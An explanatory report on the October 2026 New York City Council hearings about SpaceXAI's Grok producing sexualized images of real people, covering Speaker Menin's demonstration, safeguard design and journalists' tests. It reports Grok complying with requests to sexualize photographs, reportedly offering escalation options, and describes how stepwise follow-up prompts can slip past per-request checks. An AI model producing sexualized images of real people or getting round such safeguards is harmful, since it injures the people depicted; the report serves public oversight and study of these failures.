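# The sexualized Grok images of New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin, October 2026

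## Grok, its owner and the City Council hearing

In October 2026 Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, told a witness from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, that she had used its chatbot Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds. She asked how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls", and the witness answered that the company's safety team could look into it. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) recounts the exchange from a Council news release. The exchange raises the questions of how easily Grok sexualizes pictures of real people and how much one politician's demonstration can show about this.

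### Grok and the company behind it

Grok is a chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. People use it in its own app, on the web and on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. It can also create a picture from a written description or change a photograph that the user uploads, which is called image editing. Editing is the greater worry for people who are not famous, because the photograph supplies the face. Users can alter the resulting picture with further instructions, called follow-up prompts. Companies try to block forbidden pictures with safeguards such as checking the request, training the model to refuse, or checking the finished image.

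On X, a single request can make Grok edit an image and publish the result. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*, a user tags Grok's account in a post and asks for the edit, and Grok posts the edited image as a public reply.

News coverage uses several names for the maker of Grok, but they all refer to the same business, which was called SpaceXAI at the time of the hearings. It began as xAI. Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the new name in early July. On October 4, the day before the Council's first hearing, Musk posted that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* connects that announcement with President Donald Trump's push for the term "Super Intelligence",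 and Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) adds that Musk gave no timeline. By late November, The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) was calling the unit "SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI)". Some reporters write only "SpaceX", and the company is still xAI in the San José lawsuit that KQED covers.

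SpaceX also owns X, so the company that makes the image tool and the network where Grok posts its edits have the same parent, which is why plaintiffs tend to sue them together. Some federal agencies, including the Pentagon, also use Grok models, according to CNBC reporting that Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) summarizes.

### Sexualized images and intimate images

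Much of the evidence about Grok depends on the difference between a "sexualized image" and an "intimate image", terms that news reports often treat as the same. A sexualized image presents a person sexually, with or without nudity. For example, a photograph of a woman in office clothes becomes a sexualized image if someone alters it to show her in her underwear. "Intimate image" is a narrower legal term that usually means a picture showing nudity or a sexual act, though each law sets its own limits. The same photograph would normally qualify if it were altered to show the woman naked.

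A researcher's count of sexualized images could differ greatly from the number of illegal ones. A tester who gets Grok to produce an underwear picture may have shown that a safeguard failed without showing that anybody broke a law. The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia kept the categories separate when they sued SpaceX on November 23. The Record reports that they alleged Grok could still produce nonconsensual intimate images, as well as other sexualized images of people who had not agreed to them.

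An image is "nonconsensual" if the person in it did not agree to its being made or shared. The October 16 hearing covered two different cases. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* describes the picture of Menin as "sexualized" and uses the stronger word "explicit" for images and videos that Grok allegedly made of Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament who also testified and says she never consented. By the Council's account, Menin made her picture herself, so her demonstration is evidence of what Grok will produce but only indirect evidence of how strangers use it.

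### The Speaker and the power to subpoena

Menin leads the City Council, New York City's 51-member legislature. The Council represents 8.6 million people, according to budget testimony by Menin that the New York City Council (2026) published in February. Her first full voting session as Speaker was in mid-January, when members approved her leadership team and the year's committee assignments (New York City Council, *Speaker Menin also marks first Stated Meeting as Speaker*, 2026).

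Menin became Speaker promising tougher oversight. The subpoena, an order to appear and testify, is a strong tool for this, but the Council rarely uses it. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported that Menin had not issued one in eight months as Speaker. She issued her first a few weeks later, to SpaceXAI (Tissera, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, 2026).

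If a company ignores a Council subpoena, the Council can ask the New York State Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name) to enforce it. The Council also warned SpaceX that failure to comply could bring penalties under city law. The subpoena called for Musk or another representative of the AI unit to testify. The company could therefore choose whom to send, and the wording did not require that person to have worked on Grok's image tools.

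Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, describes the events that led Menin to subpoena SpaceXAI. Between September 15 and 17, she wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and asked them to take part in a hearing on AI safety. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic declined by the deadline of Friday, September 25, and Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, which could be served from 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI and Google agreed to take part on Sunday, and Anthropic agreed late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. The Council said SpaceXAI had not answered, and Menin issued its subpoena on Monday, September 28.

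Three of the other four companies were also reluctant to appear and agreed only under threat, but SpaceXAI did not agree before the threat expired.

Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, wrote that the inquiry would look at risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses, and ask whether these called for immediate legislation. Sexualized pictures of real people fit under privacy, or perhaps consumer protection, but were not the main focus. The Council also had bills to promote. One, which Menin sponsors, would bar companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a kill switch that lets a human shut the system down. Menin was therefore gathering evidence for a law she wanted to pass, as legislators who hold hearings generally are, and that matters when weighing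 what she later showed.

### The hearing that SpaceXAI missed

The October 5 hearing was a Committee of the Whole, a session of all 51 members, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* called rare. According to Stan, the Council billed it as the first time large AI developers would testify publicly and under oath since news emerged of several incidents with their systems. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, both policy directors, but SpaceXAI sent nobody.

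CNBC's account of the hearing, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, is mostly about catastrophe and who would be liable for it, rather than altered photographs. Menin asked the four companies about legal liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death, and concluded that none of them could put a number on the risk of "something cataclysmic happening". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, testified that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called on the industry to be more open and to slow the development of its leading models.

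Menin called SpaceXAI's absence a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the Council would go to court. On October 13 CNBC reported that the company had agreed to testify three days later before the Council's Committee on Technology. Menin attributed the change to the Council's stated plan to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The timing makes her explanation plausible, but SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment and gave no reason. Because the company agreed when it did, it remains uncertain whether the Council can enforce a subpoena against an unwilling AI developer.

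### The hearing of October 16

The second hearing was smaller. Carmen De La Rosa, who represents Marble Hill, chairs the Committee on Technology, and Menin joined the committee to question the company. Before the hearing, De La Rosa told CNBC that she expected answers on data privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protection, and that the spread of Musk's technology through the federal government made them more urgent.

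Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who deals with officials and lawmakers as SpaceXAI's senior manager of global government affairs, testified for the company under oath. When Menin described the image, Castillo Madrid offered to have the safety team look into it. On October 5, Anthropic sent the head of a technical team, while SpaceXAI sent a government relations specialist and Google and Meta sent policy staff. Someone in Castillo Madrid's position can state company policy with authority, but it is harder for her to explain why a particular safeguard let a particular image through, and her answers need to be read with that in mind.

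Devin Kim, a former SpaceXAI engineer, testified as a whistleblower and alleges that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok. Unlike Menin and Asato, he could describe the company from the inside, but he is also in dispute with it. Asato is in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI over the pictures and videos of her. Nearly everyone who testified about Grok that day, including Castillo Madrid, therefore had a stake in how the hearing affected the company.

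Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable" and said that "self-regulation is not enough". De La Rosa directed her complaint at the whole industry, saying the Council had given AI companies a chance to build trust with New Yorkers and they had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of AI systems acting outside human control. She said her committee had letters ready to follow up on the testimony and would pursue further legislation. In Paraguay, ABC Color published a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026), under a headline reporting that the Council considered the answers "hardly credible".

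## The images Menin showed and the company's answer

Menin disbelieved SpaceXAI's testimony partly because Grok had produced sexualized images of her. How much her example proves depends on what she asked Grok for, how many times she tried and which version she used. The published accounts of the hearing are short and disagree on some points.

### Three accounts of the demonstration

The Riverdale Press relied on the Council's news release. BKReader probably did too, since it tells nearly the same story. Its October 20 article places the October 5 session "last week", which is correct only if the text was written in the week of the hearing. If both reports repeat the Council's account, their agreement doesn't corroborate it, and the Council has an interest in how the story is told.

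The third account comes from EFE and seems to be based on what a reporter saw, since it describes Menin as visibly upset and quotes remarks that the other two lack. Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026), on a radio station's website, carries EFE's text. Periódico Zócalo's *Nueva York reprueba respuestas de SpaceX sobre seguridad de su IA* (2026) opens with the same sentence, and ABC Color's report also came from EFE. These Spanish-language reports therefore count as a single account.

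In all three accounts, Menin said Grok needed only seconds to generate the images. EFE reports that she said she saw it generate sexualized images with her own face, and adds that Grok offered options for making them more sexual.

The reports differ on when Menin created the image. BKReader says she demonstrated Grok's ability "during the hearing", which sounds like a live test. The Riverdale Press says she told the witness about an image she had already created, and EFE also presents her finding as an earlier one. Most likely Menin made the image beforehand and used the hearing to confront the company with it. BKReader's sentence can also be read that way, and its wording is loose elsewhere. It can be read as placing Jess Asato's testimony on October 16, whereas EFE lists her among the witnesses of October 5. The timing affects how much the demonstration proves, because people watching a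 live test also see any refusals, while someone who tests in private can choose to show only the attempt that worked.

The number of pictures is also unclear. The Riverdale Press mentions one image, EFE mentions several, and BKReader begins with "a sexualized image" and ends with "the images". These may all be true, since image tools often return several versions at once and each follow-up prompt produces another. It is not clear from any of the accounts whether Menin held a picture up for the witness, Castillo Madrid, who was attending by video link.

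In another account, attributed to Menin, she started from her official headshot and needed only a few follow-up prompts. None of the three reports mentions either detail, so both remain unconfirmed. If she did use the headshot, Grok edited an existing photograph that anyone can download. EFE's phrase about her own face fits an uploaded photograph, but it would also fit an image Grok made from a written description that included her name.

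EFE's detail about the options could be the most damaging part of the story. If a tool responds to a sexualized picture of a real person by offering ways to go further, the picture was probably within limits someone at the company chose, not something a safeguard missed by mistake. But EFE paraphrases Menin and does not describe the options. They could have been controls intended for sexual content, or general editing suggestions that looked bad next to that picture. Neither The Riverdale Press nor BKReader mentions them.

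### What the accounts leave out

These reports do not give Menin's prompts, the number of attempts she made or the number of times Grok refused, so an engineer could not reproduce her result from them. The wording of her prompts would show what kind of failure this was. If a plain request from an ordinary user was enough, the safeguard was weak or absent. If Menin had to disguise the purpose of her request, the safeguard may stop most people but not determined ones.

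The reports also leave out whether she used Grok on X, on the web or in its own app, which mode she chose and what type of account she had. X had announced limits for Grok on X in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized pictures of women and children. Its Safety account said the Grok account on X would no longer generate "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Molla reported the announcement in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, adding that the company had restricted image generation and editing through Grok on X to paid subscribers. Molla was not a subscriber but could still edit an image while writing the article, so the actual limits differed from the announced ones from the start.

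Both of those measures applied to Grok on X. If Menin tagged Grok there and received a picture of herself in her underwear, the company had broken the public promise it made nine months earlier. If she made the picture in the separate app, the January announcement, as Molla reports it, did not cover it, though the company may have had another rule that did.

The date the pictures were made is also missing. Developers can change a model or its filters at any time, so a picture made in the summer would be weak evidence about the controls in place when Castillo Madrid testified. It would be much harder for the company to explain a picture made the night before.

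The Council describes the picture as "sexualized". EFE's report links Menin's pictures to the "hypersexualized" images of women and minors it mentions just before, but the reporter, not Menin, may have made that connection. No account reports that the picture showed nudity, so it can safely be called sexualized but not intimate.

Menin could fill most of these gaps by publishing the text of her exchange with Grok without the images. SpaceXAI could probably do the same from its own records, if it keeps them and Menin tells the company which account she used.

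### The company's answer

Castillo Madrid said the safety team "could look into that specific instance". She neither disputed nor accepted Menin's account. BKReader notes that Castillo Madrid did not directly address the images.

This reply is defensible. Without the prompts and the account, even an engineer could only have guessed at the cause, and offering to investigate is better than guessing under oath.

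But Menin had asked a broader question, which was how such a picture was possible given Grok's "strict controls". A prepared witness could have answered much of that without knowing anything about Menin's session, by saying whether the company allows sexualized pictures of real adults, whether the rule differs between X and the app, and how often the controls fail when the company tests them. The subject was unlikely to be a surprise, because the public outcry over Grok's pictures of real people was almost ten months old. Castillo Madrid spoke of a "specific instance", treating the fault as isolated, although Menin had presented it as a sign of a general one. The published accounts record no evidence from Castillo Madrid that it was isolated. They also give no result from the safety team, though all of them appeared within a week of the hearing.

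Menin, who called the testimony unacceptable, also found the company's explanations totally unsatisfactory, according to EFE. (EFE translated her remarks into Spanish, so the English here gives her meaning, not her exact words.) She said that what she had seen Grok do did not fit at all with testimony that the company was focused on safety. A company can take safety seriously and still ship a control that fails, so the picture counts more directly against the claim of strict controls. Menin also cited the testimony of Devin Kim, the former employee, and called it extremely worrying that Castillo Madrid would not discuss the company's dismissal of Kim.

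De La Rosa went further and concluded that AI companies "cannot self-regulate". According to EFE, she said the Council would keep pursuing legislation, including oversight by an office of algorithmic accountability. The Grok picture gives little support to a conclusion about the whole industry, because none of the accounts describes Menin or anyone else trying the same thing with tools from Google, Meta or OpenAI. If those tools had blocked the request, the comparison would have reflected badly on SpaceXAI in particular and might even have been evidence that the other companies can regulate themselves.

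### What one success can establish

SpaceXAI's claim of "strict controls" could be true even if Grok sometimes produced sexualized pictures of real people, so Menin's picture alone doesn't disprove it. The picture would have disproved a claim that the safeguards always stop such images. A useful measure of the controls is the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produce the picture the tester was trying to obtain.

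A single success is weak evidence about that rate. Suppose Menin made one attempt and it worked. Statisticians express the uncertainty as an exact 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The bottom of the interval is the success rate at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one attempt, the chance of a success is the success rate itself, so the bottom is 2.5%. The top is 100%, because a tool that always complies would also have produced the picture. One success in one attempt is therefore compatible with a safeguard that stops 97.5% of such requests and with no safeguard at all.

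More attempts narrow the range. If the success rate is *p*, the chance of ten successes in ten independent attempts is *p*¹⁰. That equals 2.5% when *p* is about 69%, so ten out of ten would show that the tool complies more often than not. The last row below is for a tester who succeeded once in 20 attempts.

| Result of the test | Bottom of the 95% interval | Top of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
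| 1 success in 1 attempt | 2.5% | 100% |
| 3 successes in 3 attempts | 29% | 100% |
| 10 successes in 10 attempts | 69% | 100% |
| 72 successes in 72 attempts | 95% | 100% |
| 1 success in 20 attempts | 0.1% | 25% |

The image could be identical in the first and last rows. A legislator would bring one sexualized image to the hearing whether Grok produced it on the first request or after 19 refusals, and only the number of refusals would differ.

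The intervals also assume that nobody chose which attempts to show based on whether they had succeeded. If a safeguard blocks 19 out of 20 requests, a tester who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one picture. If the tester then showed only the successes, they would be weak evidence that the safeguard was poor. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Menin did this. Her phrase "within seconds" suggests that she didn't need a long session, although it may describe only how long Grok took on the attempt that worked. But she was promoting a bill, which gave her a strong reason to show her most striking result.

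The other assumption is that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Follow-up prompts violate this assumption because each starts from the picture the previous prompt produced. If Menin got several pictures from one conversation, as EFE's use of the plural might suggest, they would be closer to one success than to several. Even ten separate attempts with the same portrait and account on the same day would mainly measure how Grok handled that portrait on that day. Estimating how Grok treats people in general requires many photographs of different people and a record of every refusal.

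Still, if Menin got the picture on her first attempt, that would count heavily against the idea that Grok very rarely produces such pictures. A first-time success would be 500 times as likely if Grok produced them for one in two requests as it would be at a rate of one in a thousand. Even the rate at the bottom of the interval, 2.5%, would mean 25,000 pictures for every million similar requests. The most valuable fact missing from the record is therefore whether this was her first attempt.

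### Whether Menin's consent changes the case

SpaceXAI's best available reply rests on consent rather than statistics. Menin used her own likeness and wanted the picture, so it was consensual. Adults may make sexualized pictures of themselves, and a tool that helps them do so is not obviously failing. On this view, Menin asked for something permitted, received it and then presented it to the Council as a safety failure.

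This would be a good defense if Grok could verify that the person making the request was the person in the picture. A company could build such a check, for example by confirming a user's identity and comparing the user's face with the uploaded photograph. Castillo Madrid does not describe such a check in any of the accounts, although she had an obvious opportunity to mention one. A checkbox for declaring permission would not be enough, because a stranger could tick it as easily as Menin could. Without a real check, Menin's consent had no effect on what Grok did, and a stranger who submitted the same photograph and the same words would have been just as likely to get the picture.

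Grok's earlier history supports this answer. As Fortune (2026) reported, users discovered in late December 2025 that they could have Grok edit images from other users' profiles on X. They often requested edits to pictures of other people, many of whom had not consented. One of those people, Ashley St. Clair, is suing over sexualized pictures that she says Grok made of her. If Grok checked for the subject's permission at that time, the check did not work. SpaceXAI could have added a check between then and October, though.

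The January announcement weakens the consent defense in another way. The wording that Molla quotes bars the Grok account on X from showing real people in revealing clothing and makes no exception for people who ask for pictures of themselves. If Menin used Grok on X and the picture showed her in revealing clothing, the company's own rule prohibited it even with her consent. The defense is stronger if she used the app, where SpaceXAI may have allowed more.

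SpaceXAI could settle most of this by stating whether Grok checks that a user is the person in the photograph. Menin could have tested this by asking a colleague to make the same request, using Menin's photograph, from the colleague's own account. If Grok had refused the colleague but complied with Menin, the company would have had a real answer to her question.

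## How an image tool alters a photograph and where safeguards act

If Menin started from her official headshot, Grok had only a picture of her face and a written instruction, and it invented nearly everything else. Developers design image editors to fill in what a photograph leaves out. Most people use this ability for harmless edits, such as extending the background of a holiday photo or seeing how a coat would look on them, but it also lets a stranger sexualize a portrait.

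### From a portrait to a new picture

The editor first converts the photograph and the instruction into numbers. A model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large set of examples, uses those numbers to generate a picture. Many image models use a method called diffusion, which starts from random visual noise and removes a little at each step until what remains fits both the photograph and the instruction. Others build the picture patch by patch. inference.sh's *Grok Imagine Image Pro*, a vendor's blog post, reports that a Grok model called Aurora works this way. The editor that SpaceXAI released in August 2026 may work differently.

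Unless the user marks a region to change, the model usually redraws the whole picture, including the parts that look the same. The face stays recognizable because developers train editing models to preserve whatever the instruction doesn't cover. The model draws everything else from patterns in its training images, such as how a neck meets the shoulders and how cloth hangs. A headshot is therefore enough for it to draw a plausible body, even if the person's face was never in its training data. That body may look nothing like the real one, but anyone who knows the person will recognize the face.

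Outsiders know little about the pictures Grok was trained on. In an August 2025 letter asking for an investigation, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) wrote that xAI did not disclose its training data, which probably included many photographs of real people. The letter cites research by Rachel Hong and colleagues, who found 102 million images of real people in one popular dataset even after attempts to clean it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing which data from its own products it uses for training. The training data matters because a model trained on very few sexual pictures would be bad at producing them. A developer could therefore make the tool safer by leaving such pictures out, but would then struggle to offer an adult mode like xAI's.

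### Where a company can intervene

The earliest safeguard limits who may use the tool. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image functions to paying subscribers and said it wanted to hold people who abused them accountable, according to PBS. Subscribers leave payment details, which should make misuse easier to trace. But payment doesn't show the purpose of an edit, and a subscriber can upload the same portrait as anyone else. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, the tool still needs a way to determine which edits to allow. Location limits have a similar gap because they depend on where the user is. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, objects that Grok does not verify where the person in the picture lives.

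The company can then check the request before the model draws anything, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden ones. Some classifiers also examine the uploaded photograph. A check at this stage can stop an openly sexual request with little computation, but it can't detect what the model will add on its own. For example, a check on the wording would not have caught the problem that users described to PiunikaWeb (2025) in October 2025. They said they had uploaded innocent photographs of two people sitting together and asked for a normal video, and Grok had tried to make the pair kiss.

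Developers can also train the model to refuse, or to produce a harmless version of what the user asked for. The model processes the words and the photograph together, so it can respond to a combination that a word filter would miss. But it learns this behavior from examples and may not apply it to requests unlike those examples.

A check on the finished image can block nudity or a sexual pose regardless of how the user worded the request. It is less useful for telling whether the person is real, unless it can also compare the image with the uploaded photograph. Images of people in swimwear or underwear are also hard to check, because the company has to decide which ones count as sexual.

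OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of how these layers work together in a rival product. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, used an automated grader to identify the images that broke the company's rules, and counted how many of those each check would have caught. It tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

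| OpenAI's test | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the request check missed 156 forbidden images, and the image check then caught 129 of them. Thinking mode produced a much smaller share of forbidden images, which OpenAI credits to training, but the checks missed a larger share of those that remained, perhaps because training had removed the obvious cases. Overall, forbidden images got past all the safeguards in about 0.9% of attempts in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

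These figures cover violence and other subjects as well as sexual content, and OpenAI chose both the prompts and the grader. They can't be used as an estimate for Grok, but they show that a company can measure each layer of its safeguards and publish the results.

SpaceXAI's disclosures are much vaguer. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), in a case that Offlimits brought, quotes a letter of March 6 from lawyers for xAI and X. In a passage about images of children, the letter mentions input filters that reject certain classes of sensitive requests. For adults it refers only to "stringent technical safeguards", and the quoted passages give no figures. Grok probably also checks finished images. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* and Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* both describe filters on input and output.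 In the October 2025 complaints, users reported seeing the model start on adult content before moderation blocked it, which is also consistent with an output check. This is an inference from similar products and users' reports, and it doesn't establish how strict Grok's checks are.

Once an image exists, xAI depends on someone reporting it. Under its *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), published in May, people can report real or AI-made images without an account, and the company promises to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim has to know about the image and find the conversation or link that contains it. The process can't remove a picture that a user has saved and shared privately. It covers "intimate or sexually explicit settings", so a person whose portrait was altered to show her in underwear can't be sure the company would accept her report.

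Companies can also sue users. In July 2026 SpaceXAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). A lawsuit may deter others, but it comes after the safeguards have failed to prevent the images.

### Small edits and missing consent

When a user sends a series of follow-up prompts, as Menin reportedly did, each request may be ordinary enough to come from a clothing shop. Whether the series sexualizes someone depends on how the last picture differs from the original photograph, and a check that receives only the newest prompt cannot measure that difference. Judging the series requires the whole conversation and the original photograph. It also requires a record that the picture began as a photograph of a real person, because after the first edit the tool is working on an image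 it generated itself.

SpaceXAI built its newest editor for repeated changes. According to xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), the tool preserves what the user puts in "across generations and edits". This helps someone adjusting an advertisement, but a person in a portrait may also remain recognizable after many alterations. OpenAI's published figures do not separate single requests from edits made over several steps, so they don't show how much weaker a system's protection is when users work gradually.

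Consent is a different problem because a photograph contains no record of it, so better image recognition would not help. Menin presumably agreed to the publication of her headshot, but not necessarily to every possible alteration of it.

SpaceXAI, which now uses the name SpaceXSI in its documents, leaves it to users to obtain consent. The October 27 version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires users to promise that they have obtained the necessary consents when their content includes a person's likeness. The promise may help the company in a dispute with a user, but it does not verify that the person consented. In the Amsterdam case, the companies did not dispute that Grok had made a video of a partly undressed real person without checking for consent.

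A company can avoid the question of consent by refusing to sexualize any photograph of a real person. Adults then can't make such pictures of themselves, and some swimwear sellers will find the tool useless. Google offers developers a broader restriction, a setting that turns off the generation of people or faces.

### How Grok's limits changed

Grok's adult features came before most of its published limits. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* dates the "spicy" mode, which relaxed protections on adult content, to July 2025. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) covered the mode on August 5 and remarked that xAI was celebrating the lack of guardrails. That month, Mashable (2025) found that the image tool, Grok Imagine, readily made suggestive pictures and videos but stopped short of nudity, kissing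 and sexual acts. This suggests that the tool had a limit, but one that still allowed clearly sexualized images.

Common Sense Media (2026) says people had used the Grok account on X to make sexually explicit fakes of real people since summer 2025, before the editing feature was introduced. In October, PiunikaWeb's users reported that Grok had stopped turning uploaded images into videos, though xAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

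Around December 29, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images posted on the network. X first responded officially to the outcry on January 3. It threatened users who made illegal images and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The companies later told the Amsterdam court that they had strengthened the safeguards for children on January 4.

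The main changes for pictures of adults followed, and each applied to only some of the places where people use Grok.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Grok on X | Website | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Images only for paying subscribers | Requests to the Grok account | No | No |
| January 14 | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Requests to the Grok account | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
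| January 20 | Further limits on real people in revealing clothing | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| August 7 | New editor, Image 2.0 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| August 14 | Current written ban on sexualizing real people's images | X's own terms apply | Yes | Yes |

The January 9 paywall covered only one way of reaching Grok's image tool. Nolan (2026) quotes Grok's announcement that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", but PiunikaWeb (2026) found that people who didn't pay could still edit images in the app and on the website. The "edit image" button on X also remained open, Gold reported for CNN in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*.

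X's statement of January 14, quoted by DW, contained two rules. The first banned all users of the Grok account, wherever they were, from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The second covered generating such pictures, which X promised to block only for users in places where the law forbids them. Editing Menin's headshot in this way through the Grok account would therefore have broken the first rule anywhere, while generating a picture of her from a description might have been allowed, depending on local law.

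On the same day, Musk wrote that with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, but not real ones, in line with R-rated films. Applying that rule requires distinguishing real people from invented ones. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests that the person is real, although people also upload AI-generated portraits.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share of sampled images from the Grok account on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to under 10% by January 13 and 14. Much of that fall came before X announced its new rules or on the same day, so the paywall or an unannounced change may have caused it. The Grok website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than X, including nudity. A separate PBS report found that X's measures had not stopped the standalone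 app from making explicit images.

The companies' lawyers wrote that tighter limits had applied worldwide, on both the website and X, since at least January 20. They did not list the app, and the judge said it was unclear why. The judge also saw a contradiction in the companies' claim that Grok could not make sexual images of children and their argument that no one could guarantee complete compliance. On March 26 the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing undressed images of Dutch residents without their express consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes a lawyer for Offlimits who said the companies would have to withdraw the function worldwide.

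By then, people could also use Grok Imagine through other companies' products. TechSpot reported that xAI had released an interface for this in late January, and Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image* documents one such service, which accepts reference photographs. Unlike a filter on X, a safeguard trained into the model would carry over to these services.

Musk's position on adult content had changed little. In March he said that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer, and SpaceX still listed the spicy features as a risk in its stock market filing. X's safety team said in April that it prohibited users from undressing real people with its tools. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* later reported that such images were still on Grok's website and disappeared only after inquiries to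 the company.

The August 7 release added editing features but, judging from the announcement, did not change the rules on real people. The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade* describes tools for altering one region of a picture and for combining up to five reference images. If Menin used the website or app after August 7, she may have been testing a different model from the one behind the January scandal.

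### The written rules at the time of the hearing

In January 2025, xAI's Acceptable Use Policy (2025) barred "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and violating anyone's privacy, but did not mention undressing people. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that a specific ban was in place by July 12, 2026. Another ConductAtlas record (2026) lists the policy's last update as May 11, so the ban may date from then, months after the scandal.

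The SpaceXAI (2026) policy that took effect on August 14 forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". The second phrase is broad enough to cover sexualized pictures without nudity, which weakens the defense that the app's rules may have permitted Menin's picture. SpaceXAI could reply that the clause appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy or publicity rights, and that Menin could hardly violate her own. The clause leaves unclear whether a person may sexualize their own photograph.

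The October 27 terms do not cover Grok on X, where users must accept X's terms instead. SpaceXAI's written ban therefore does not automatically apply on the network where the scandal began, although X has announced similar limits.

The policy also forbids "adversarial prompting" and bypassing safeguards without the company's written consent, unless the user belongs to an official red team, a group a company authorizes to attack its own systems. An independent researcher who tests Grok's limits on images of real people risks losing the account used for the test.

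## Tests in which people tried to make Grok produce such images

Journalists have run most of the published tests of how Grok edits photographs of real people, several of them soon after X announced its January 2026 restrictions. The largest test is the most useful for judging Menin's demonstration because the testers counted both failed and successful attempts.

### The Reuters test

Nine reporters from the news agency Reuters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on February 3, 2026, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts.

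The reporters invented stories to go with the photographs. They told Grok that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and sometimes that the person was shy or had survived abuse. These details gave Grok an explicit reason to refuse, whereas there is no report that Menin gave it one.

Reuters counted a request as successful if Grok returned a sexualized image. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither. The last column below gives the exact 95% interval calculated from each count.

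| Dates in 2026 | Requests | Sexualized images | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% | 51% to 81% |

Over both rounds Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, or 76%.

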